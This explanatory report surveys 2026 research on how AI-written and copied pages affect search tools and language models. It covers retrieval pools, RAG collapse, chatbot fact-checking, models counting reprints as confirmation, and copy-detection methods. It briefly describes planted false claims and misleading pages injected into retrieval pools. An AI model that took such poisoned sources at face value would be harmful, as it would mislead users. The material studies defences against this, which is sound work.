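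In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company Naver tested what happens as rewrites fill the pool of pages a search tool can choose from. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. A small language model then wrote 20 new pages per question, each combining a random selection of the ten originals. The researchers added these to the pool one at a time, until two-thirds of it was AI-written.

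By then, rewrites made up 81 percent of the top ten results from BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, and 87 percent of the pages that the answering model cited. With a ranker based on a language model, the figures were similar, at 80 and 82 percent. Yet the share of correct answers hardly changed, from about 68 percent at the start to 68 to 70 percent at the end. Another model judged the rewrites correct more often than the originals.

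A loss of evidence can go unnoticed when the answers are still good. Each pool ended with 30 pages, but every rewrite drew on the original ten, so the pool had at most ten evidence roots.

Yu and colleagues also added pages in which a model had replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. With BM25, these misleading pages made up 24 percent of the top results when they were half the pool and 19 percent when they were two-thirds. The ranker based on a language model kept almost all of them out of the top results. Even with BM25, the answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Ray's and Germain's inventions were much more successful, probably because they had no competition, while each misleading page here competed with ten ordinary search results.

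In *RAG Collapse*, the academic version of Graphite's report, Druck and Smith (2026) study the last step of the loop, in which a tool's answers become its sources. They gave a model real web pages, asked it the same question ten times, and had it expand one of its answers into an article without changing the content. In one version of the simulation, the article replaced one of the original pages. In the most realistic version, it joined a pool that the model searched. They repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

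For comparison questions, Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. Asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists. After five rounds of replacement, every list had the same names. One streamer whom half of the original answers had mentioned now appeared in all of them, and another who had come up often was gone. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. Chance had therefore helped determine which names appeared in what would look like a firm consensus.

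Of the 1,528 simulations, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. That figure includes questions that had collapsed before the model saw any of its own writing. In some groups of advice questions, almost a third had. The change is clearer in the largest experiment, where collapse rose from 7 to 74 percent of 742 comparison questions. In the replacement version, a single article by the model among five to ten pages was enough to raise collapse from 3 to 23 percent of comparison questions.

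The models tended to cite their own articles. A model cited 39 percent of the articles it had written, compared with 9 percent of other AI-written pages and 7 percent of human-written ones. This was partly because its own articles answered the question more directly. But among pages that scored full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the gap was still 38 to 13 percent. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the models favoured their own style or pages that matched the answer they would have given anyway.

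These simulations differ greatly from the live web. Nobody published competing pages while they ran, and each article answered the exact question the model would face again. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions, where identical answers are desirable, so their results concern variety and do not show that false claims prevail over true ones. Axios noted that the work comes from a company with a stake in AI search and does not prove that real search tools are collapsing. OpenAI responded that it constantly refines how its search ranks pages.

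### Slower contamination through training

The planted claims reached users within a day because search tools read the live web. Model-written pages can also reach users more slowly, when developers train a new model on them. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, argues that people have worried about contaminated training data while search tools were already using contaminated pages to answer questions.

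The worry about training became prominent in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a paper in Nature on what they called model collapse. They found that when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, their text loses rare material first, becomes less varied, and eventually stops resembling the original data. Druck and Smith explain this loss with the example of a fair die rolled ten times, followed by a new die whose faces come up as often as they did in those ten rolls. There is a 73 percent chance that at least one number never came up. The new die can never roll a missing number, so each further generation can lose more numbers but cannot recover any.

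The result depends on what goes into each generation. If the builder also included fresh rolls of the original die, a missing number could return. Human writing that does not come from models is the web's equivalent of those fresh rolls. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) what would supply future models if people stopped producing it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* (2026) that training on other models' outputs can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make the models more alike on tasks they share.

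False claims that a model finds through search need a different remedy from those it learned in training. A search tool can stop repeating a false page once the page and its copies are gone or the tool ranks them lower, but deleting the page does not remove a claim that a model has already learned from it.

### How often chatbots reject false claims

The planted claims show that chatbots can be misled, but a broader test found that they usually aren't. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all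 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also compared complete failures, in which nothing challenged the story. For ordinary search results, this meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots had fewer complete failures than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results had more. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

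Chatbots sometimes considered where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Meta AI did worse with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, attributing it to the magazine Le Point when it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

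Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a less favourable result on August 28, 2026. Since February its reporters had been asking several models about claims they were about to fact-check, and in five months they recorded 39 major errors. The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 stories linked to foreign governments | Claims circulating in Britain and abroad |
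| Typical question | Did this event happen, or why did it? | Is this image or video what people say it is? |
| Timing | Mid-July 2026, up to seven months after a story appeared | Just before Full Fact published its article, and again afterwards |
| Wording | One neutral and one leading question per story | Neutral |
| Models | Six chatbots, as the public uses them | Three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, through developer interfaces |
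| Result | About three-quarters debunked | 39 major errors, with no total number of questions |

Without the total number of answers, nobody can turn Full Fact's 39 errors into a rate to compare with NPR's. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves.

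The type of material tested probably explains much of the difference. Of the 33 errors that Full Fact recorded before publishing, 27 concerned an image or a video. Several models accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real, and Grok mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. A model can compare a written report about a shelled monastery with other reports, but the only text about a new image may be its false caption. Full Fact also asked its first question before it had published its correction, which recreated the data void that helped Ray and Germain.

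By the later questions, Full Fact's corrections were online, and all the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed their answers. Some other answers did not change, and two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from a Moon mission. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

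A chatbot that corrects itself by citing Full Fact has found a more reliable report, but it may not have examined the picture itself. It would have had little evidence to use if Full Fact had not checked the picture first.

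## Whether language models treat copies as confirmation

A search tool that repeats a planted claim may have counted the pages that agree, or it may have accepted the claim from the first page it opened. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can give a model a fixed set of documents and no way to search. They then vary how many documents repeat a claim, or what they tell the model about where the documents came from.

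### One report against three reprints

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had four language models read news reports and judge whether a claim was true or false. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". The models could know nothing about these people, and without a report they accepted at most 1 percent of the claims.

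Each judge then saw the claim in one report, or in three, five or ten reports with identical text from different invented outlets. Some versions included a note that the reports were all reprints of the same wire story (a story that a news agency sends to many outlets) and were one source. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that run on a researcher's own computer, and the two Gemini models are larger models from Google. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each judge accepted.

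| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with note | 10 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 55 | 44 | 74 | 51 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 86 | 85 | 0 | 0 |

When the two small judges saw three reprints of a story instead of one report, Llama 3.2's answer changed from False to True on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4's on 55. No answer changed the other way. Some increase would be defensible if each outlet's editor might have vetted the story before printing it, but phi4's increase from 21 to 90 percent True would be reasonable only if that vetting were very reliable. The note about the shared source made no significant difference to either judge's answers.

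Gemini Flash accepted 93 percent of the claims after seeing one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 64 to 76 percent with copies, but this could be chance, since 22 answers changed to True and 12 changed to False. Different wording had a much larger effect on Pro. It accepted all 80 claims when the three reports stated them in different words, even though such reports may all repeat a single original.

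Both small judges accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they were not simply counting reports. Longer prompts don't fully explain the drop. When Metales and colleagues mixed three copies with seven reports about other claims, phi4's acceptance rate was still 93 percent, though Llama 3.2's fell to 40 percent. Some of phi4's answers to the ten-copy prompt were cut off before a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate from 50 to 61 percent. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies were attributed to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent.

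A forced choice between True and False might exaggerate the effect, so Metales and colleagues also ran a version that allowed "Unsure". Copies still led phi4 and Gemini Pro to answer True more often. After one report, phi4 answered True for 33 percent of the claims and Unsure for the rest. After three copies, it answered True for 96 percent. Gemini Pro answered True for 11 percent after one report, 59 percent after three copies and 100 percent after three differently worded reports.

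### What a note about the source changes

With the note, Gemini Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the false claims. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so a model that discounted the copies correctly would have accepted 64 percent of the false claims, as Pro did after a single report. With the note, Pro also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so a news filter built on it would block real stories that came from one agency.

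Part of that fall comes from the True-or-False format. When Pro could also answer Unsure, it did so for every claim that carried the note, and for 89 percent of the claims after one ordinary report. With that option, the note brought Pro back close to its view after a single report, which matches the arithmetic.

Metales and colleagues then varied what the prompt disclosed about three reports. In one version, a table listed the outlet and original source of each report, with the same wire-story number every time and no instruction about what to do with it. These are again percentages of false claims accepted:

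| Three reports | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with a table showing one wire story | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Identical, with a false note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Differently worded, no note | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Differently worded, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash responded more to the bare table than to the note, which suggests that a record of lineage can work better than advice about it. Neither affected phi4. The false note of independence did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance, so Pro followed only the notes that gave a reason for doubt. Attributing three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News also made phi4 and Pro accept fewer of them, perhaps because rival newsrooms rarely publish the same words.

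### When counting each source once makes the answer worse

These acceptance rates show that judges responded to copies, but not how confident the judges should have been. Shao and colleagues could calculate the correct confidence because their two-level model of sources and reports has an exact answer. They turned the model into 2,976 puzzles, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt gave the starting probability, both error rates, the dependence δ, and which reports came from which source, which was all the information the calculation required.

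Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest of the six models tested, came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. They correctly gave nearly identical answers whether a report was replaced by a copy of another report or by a paraphrase of it. A new report from the same source changed their answers by exactly the right amount.

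Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it in every puzzle. At δ = 0, this raised their mismatch, the average squared difference from the exact probability, from almost zero to 0.044.

The instruction did harm because, at δ = 0, reports from the same source have independent errors, so all six reports carry full weight. Suppose one source's three reports all support a claim, while the other source's first report denies it and its next two support it. Starting from even odds, five reports for and one against give a probability of 92 percent. A model that keeps only the earliest report from each source is left with one for and one against, which gives 50 percent. Even the exact probabilities have an average squared error of 0.133 against the truth, because six imperfect reports leave some uncertainty. The instruction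 increased that error by a third.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the opposite problem. It gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence:

| Dependence δ | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight Haiku gave them | Haiku's mismatch without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
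| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

At δ = 1, a source's second and third reports always match its first, so they add no information. Haiku still gave three such reports a weight of 2.9, almost as much as three independent reports. When two sources agree, that weight implies a probability of about 97 percent, but the correct figure is 77.5 percent. The instruction "Count each source once" is exactly right at δ = 1, and Haiku followed it closely enough to remove almost all of its error. At δ = 0, the same instruction tripled Haiku's error.

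How often a model followed the instruction was a poor guide to whether the instruction helped. GPT-6 Luna, run without reasoning, had mostly stayed too close to the starting probability. When the rule required a different answer at δ = 0, Luna gave that answer in only 1 of 415 puzzles. Its mismatch still fell by 0.014, because the instruction happened to push its answers towards the exact ones. Two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) also improved most at full dependence, though their answers rarely matched the rule.

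A gentler note avoided most of the harm. It said that a copy adds no information, that different reports from one source may add some, and that the reader should neither overcount nor undercount. The note never raised the mismatch of the four commercial models by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence. But it reduced Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the blunt instruction. Gao and colleagues' *Copies or Sources?* (2026), which Shao and colleagues also cite, found that statements about sources could weaken a model's response to documents that were not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. That loss is small compared with the 0.619 that one report is worth in Shao and colleagues' puzzles.

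The gap between the models may partly reflect how much they worked through the problem. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering. Haiku ran with its separate reasoning mode off, but it could still write out its calculation. In a later run, Shao and colleagues told Haiku to write only the answer. Its average output fell from 189 tokens (pieces of words) to 15, and the number of answers within a tenth of a point of the exact answer fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

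Another follow-up withheld the two error rates and the value of δ, and described the dependence only in words, as one of four ordered levels. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Nobody can compute an exact answer from a verbal description, so those misses are not necessarily mistakes. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight as the dependence rose. At δ = 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70, which for two agreeing sources means answering 91 percent instead of 89. So without the parameters, the strongest models still discounted agreeing reports sensibly, but less precisely. This run came after the main one, and Opus and Haiku ran through a different service, so the missing numbers may not account for the whole change.

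### Repetition against a more reliable source

In those puzzles every source was equally reliable, but on the web the most common claim may come from the less reliable source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. One table might come from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models had to choose between the two answers, and the researchers measured how much each source's name shifted the probability of its answer.

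When each table appeared once, the models generally favoured governments first, then newspapers, and individuals and social media users last. That preference reversed when the social media user's table appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues separated the effect of repeated text from the effect of more supporters:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the preference, in percentage points |
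|---|---|
| One user's table, printed twice | 30 |
| Two users, each with their own identical table | 34 |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 |

A second user could provide independent evidence, but repeating one user's table adds none. Even so, the models shifted a lot when the same table appeared twice and only a little when a second user was named.

Llama 3.2 was tested in both this study and the judge experiment, where three copies from one outlet did not persuade it at all. The two experiments measured persuasion differently. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between conflicting answers and recorded any change in the answers' probabilities, so they could detect small effects. Metales and colleagues asked about a claim that nothing contradicted and recorded only whether the final answer was True.

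Prompting the models to assess the credibility of the sources, with a warning that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice," helped, but in most cases the repeated claim still changed their original ranking of sources. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, so that its answer probabilities when a table was repeated matched those of the untrained version when the table appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in the contest between governments and social media users from 33 points to 7, although the training had used neither kind of source. The repeated tables were word-for-word copies, so the result does not show that the model would also discount a reworded copy.

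### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Models may fail to discount copies because they don't notice the shared origin. Medical papers provide a realistic test, since one clinical trial often produces several. The later papers can contain new information, such as results after a longer follow-up, but they describe the same patients and share any flaw in how the trial was run. Reviewers who combine medical evidence therefore count all the papers from one trial as a single study.

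In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models the first report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They then showed the models a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE, and asked which was independent. GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when asked in fresh conversations to assess the drug from only the two STRIVE papers, it marked the later one as independent corroboration all five times.

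The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. GPT-5.5 made this mistake when a new paper reported on patients already covered in an earlier one. Another 45 runs, across nine medical claims, served as controls and either repeated a passage exactly or added nothing. GPT-5.5 never treated the evidence as new in those runs.

The finding is clear but narrow. The 15 errors come from repeated attempts at three medical claims, so they are not 15 separate cases. Each error is also a wrong label on a form, and a model could mislabel the second paper and still give it a reasonable weight. Krishna and colleagues also collected scores for support and confidence, but they based their finding on the label because a later paper can add useful detail without being a second study.

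On two further claims, the researchers added trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four out of five attempts to none on both claims. It still credited papers from separate trials every time, so it did not treat all single-source claims as suspect, as Gemini Pro had. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the error in every attempt.

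Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap with fictional disputes. Two sources disagreed about a fact such as an object's location. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time, but when the researchers swapped the two track records, it still believed the same source as before. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always changed which source it believed after the swap.

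Zhang and colleagues' results on copies are more encouraging. They repeated one report, then had a second speaker relay the same evidence, and then gave the second speaker separate evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the models' choices. A negative number means a move in the opposite direction.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence |
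|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |

All eleven models with usable answers in this comparison changed their choices more in response to separate evidence than to a second speaker alone. But in another set of disputes, where the sources' track records also varied, separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point, probably because the model was deciding almost entirely by track record. Irrelevant features could matter as much as where the evidence came from. For example, changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

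These disputes had no correct answer, so a larger movement is not always better. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, most of the larger models answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time, even though they had differed in how they weighed the conflicting reports.

A model can also ignore the result of its own check. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials in which twelve models received a proposed answer from a tool or another source. In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. They measured separately whether a model could judge the proposed answer and whether it then used that answer. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem.

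Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula. Let v be the proposed answer and y an alternative. The odds that the model will give v instead of y are

odds after = (odds before)^w × e^t

where t is the push from the outside source and w is the weight that the model's earlier view keeps. A rational reader would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured values ran from 0.20 to 0.65. If a model first favoured 127 over 137 by 9 to 1, a weight of 0.4 would reduce that to 2.4 to 1 before the calculator's answer had added any push of its own.

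This helps explain their finding that the same evidence can improve a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose two models, one right 60 percent of the time on its own and the other 95 percent, always adopt the answer of a tool that is right 80 percent of the time. The first becomes more accurate and the second less. Repeated messages had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, but a single wrong message could override a correct check.

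### Why strong models pass one test and fail another

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted shared sources almost perfectly, yet GPT-5.5 counted one trial as two after showing that it could tell the trials apart. The medical task left more for the model to work out. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, the prompt specified which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were related, and the answer had to be a single probability. The model had to work out what the dependence implied in order to answer. The medical question was about the evidence as a whole, and the prompt did not group the papers by trial. The model had to identify that two papers came from the same trial, work out why that mattered, and apply it without being told to.

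If that is the explanation, supplying the missing step should fix the error, and for the stronger models it did. GPT-5.5 avoided the mistake in all five attempts when Krishna and colleagues either told it how the kidney papers were related or gave it a general rule about papers from one study. Two Qwen models that had almost ignored track records began to use them when Zhang and colleagues restated the facts in an organised list and added a rule for weighing them. Swapping the records then moved the models' choices by about 65 points, up from 1 and 5. Much of that gain came from the rule, since the list alone produced shifts of only 25 and 18 points.

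Supplying the step did not work for every model. Qwen3-4B still counted one kidney trial as two even when the prompt stated the relation outright, and phi4 did not use either the note or the table about a shared wire story. These models may be unable to discount copies, as well as failing to do so by default.

Differences between model generations could also explain some of the conflict. None of these studies gave the same model both the puzzles and the trial papers, and GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol might handle the trial papers correctly without any rule.

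### What fixed documents cannot show about live search

Claims about invented people isolate the effect of repetition, but they also leave a judge no other evidence to use. Metales and colleagues found that the judges accepted true and false claims of this kind at nearly the same rates, because nothing in the prompt distinguished them. When the false claims were about facts the models already knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7 to 24 percent and Gemini Pro's from 6 to 16 percent. Most searches fall between these cases, since a user may ask about a new event involving people and places the model knows. The acceptance rates therefore don't show what share of false claims a search agent would believe.

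The experimenters also supplied the lineage of the reports, and it was usually correct. In a live search, the agent has to infer who copied whom from dates, links and shared errors, and it can get this wrong. Gemini Pro's acceptance of three differently worded reports fell from 100 to 36 percent when a note described them as rewrites of one story. If the reports had been independent, a model that reacted this way would have discounted good evidence. The experiments measured how models respond to a statement about lineage, and a model that responds well may still be poor at working out the lineage itself.

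Real pages also contain dates, hedges and several claims at once, and they come from outlets with reputations, whereas the invented-people test gave its judges little more than an outlet's name and a sentence. Several of the models, including Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.2, are also old and well behind the systems in use in late 2026, so their acceptance rates are better evidence of how copies can mislead a model than of how often copies mislead current ones.

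These models also could not look for more evidence. After Gemini Pro answered Unsure to a claim from a single wire story, it could do nothing more. A search agent could find the original story, look for a record of the event, or stop and report that it had one source. A test without search cannot show which it would choose.

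## Tracing reports back to a shared origin

Some small models ignored even a correct note about a shared source, so it may be safer to have a separate program first group the reports by the original evidence behind them and show the model only the result.

### Matching sequences of words

The usual way to find copies is near-duplicate detection, which looks for long stretches of identical wording. Metales and colleagues built such a detector for news articles.

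The detector first splits each article into all its overlapping five-word sequences. "The council closed the old swimming pool on Friday after an inspection" has twelve words, so it has eight sequences. A reprint that stops at "Friday" has five, all of which are in the original. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either, which here is 5/8, or 0.63.

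Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take 20 billion comparisons, so the detector uses MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the detector keeps the smallest number from each article. Two articles have the same smallest number when it comes from a sequence they share, and the probability of that equals their Jaccard similarity. The detector repeats this with 64 hash functions and uses the fraction of matches to estimate the similarity. At a true similarity of 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06. The detector uses an index to find articles whose numbers partly match and skips all other pairs.

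The detector then links two articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity is at least 0.6, and joins the links into chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three are in one chain, even if the similarity between A and C is below 0.6. Only 5 percent of chains with three or more articles contained such a pair. A chain shows that articles resemble one another, but not which one came first or where its information came from.

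### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues ran the detector on 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. It linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and left out many articles' near-copies.

An AI assistant drafted labels for 150 of the linked pairs, and two of the researchers checked a subset. Only 52 pairs carried the same news-agency story. Another 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were licensed material such as columns, 8 reproduced a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of the false matches, but also 7 real ones.

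To measure what the detector missed, the researchers altered copies of 200 articles. In one set, they removed the agency credit and the first line and cut the last 30 percent, as a local paper might. The detector linked 92 percent of these reprints to their originals. The researchers also had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite the articles in new words while keeping the facts, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites. Changing every fifth word is enough to leave no five-word sequence intact.

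The 92 percent applies to light edits, and real newspapers may change stories more. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had people identify every reprinted story on the front pages of hundreds of American newspapers on selected days between 1930 and 1974. The average pair of reprints had a five-word similarity of 0.23, partly because editors shortened stories and partly because the scanning software misread letters. MinHash-style matching scored 73.7 and a neural network trained on pairs of reprints scored 91.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect grouping. The network could process 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics card.

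### Looking for new names and numbers

A rewrite changes the wording of an article but usually keeps its names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find other witnesses and other numbers. Metales and colleagues used this difference in what they call an entity-novelty test. A program extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from two reports, and calculates

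novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

If the later report mentions Leeds, Friday, the council leader, a lifeguard and a trade union, and the earlier one mentions only the first three, then two of the five details are new, so the novelty is 0.4. The test treats anything below 0.4 as a copy, so this report barely passes as independent.

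| Later report | Median novelty | Share the test called a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4, told to invent extra details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The third row covers 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, but had little wording in common. The test detected only 11 of these pairs, because journalists who rework a press release usually add names and figures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would detect 30 percent of these pairs but would also mislabel 5 percent of the independent reports.

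Those additions may be new evidence on some points. An article might repeat a press release's count of closed pools and then quote a lifeguard about one of them. It copies the press release on the number of closures but is an original report on the lifeguard's pool, so the agent should group articles according to the claim it is checking. The novelty test, however, gives the whole article a single score. It also doesn't account for what the article asserts, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" can get the same score.

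Word overlap was better than novelty at ranking the journalists' articles. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, it scored the same-source pair as more alike 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 63 percent for the entity tests. But all of these pairs scored below 0.2, far under the detector's threshold of 0.6. A much lower threshold might catch some of the same-source pairs, but it could also produce more false links.

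### Showing the judge one report per chain

Once a program has found the chains, the simplest filter keeps only the earliest report from each. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. A judge model then decided which claims a smaller model should learn. It received either all the reports of a claim, up to ten, or one from each chain that the word-matching detector and the novelty test found. The table gives the percentage of claims each judge accepted.

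| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
| False, spread by reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two sources that coordinate | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The filter removed most of the copied falsehoods, but it also lowered the share of true claims the models accepted, by about 2 points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 lost nearly a third of the true claims it had been accepting, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

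The result for reprints is too favourable because the researchers had found those chains with the same word-matching detector. In a simulation that used the measured detection rate of 92 percent, phi4 accepted 33 percent of the reprinted falsehoods. If a false claim has ten copies and the detector misses each with a probability of 8 percent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. The judge then receives what looks like a second source. Across four judges, the filter in this simulation cut acceptance of reprinted falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least because it usually accepted a claim on the first report.

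The results on the rewrites are more convincing because the rewrites did not come from the detector. The novelty test caught every copy in 17 of 20 sets of ten rewrites. This was better than the simulation had predicted because the test tended to miss either several rewrites of the same article or none.

Keeping only the earliest report made answers worse in some of Shao and colleagues' puzzles, but it is safer here because dropping a reprint doesn't discard a separate observation.

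### What shared mistakes reveal

Some sources publish lists of facts instead of articles, so there is little wording to compare. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to detect copying from the facts themselves. In the paper's example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copy Source 3, and Source 5 adds a mistake of its own.

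| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

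A majority vote gives wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share three mistakes, while Sources 1 and 2 agree only on true answers. Accurate sources will agree without copying because there is only one true answer. There are many possible wrong answers, so two independent sources will rarely choose the same one. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare this reasoning to how teachers detect copying in a multiple-choice quiz.

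Let ε be the probability that an independent entry is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's entries that it copies. Under Dong and colleagues' model, each entry that two sources have in common multiplies the odds that they are dependent by

- (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) if they give the same true answer
- cn/ε + 1 − c if they give the same false answer
- 1 − c if they give different answers

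With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100, a shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and a shared mistake multiplies them by 400. One shared mistake is therefore as much evidence of copying as 33 shared true answers. If there were only two possible wrong answers, a shared mistake would multiply the odds by only 8.2. A shared mistake is also weaker evidence when the sources are often wrong. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that are right only 20 percent of the time name the same wrong state capital, which multiplies the odds by about 49.

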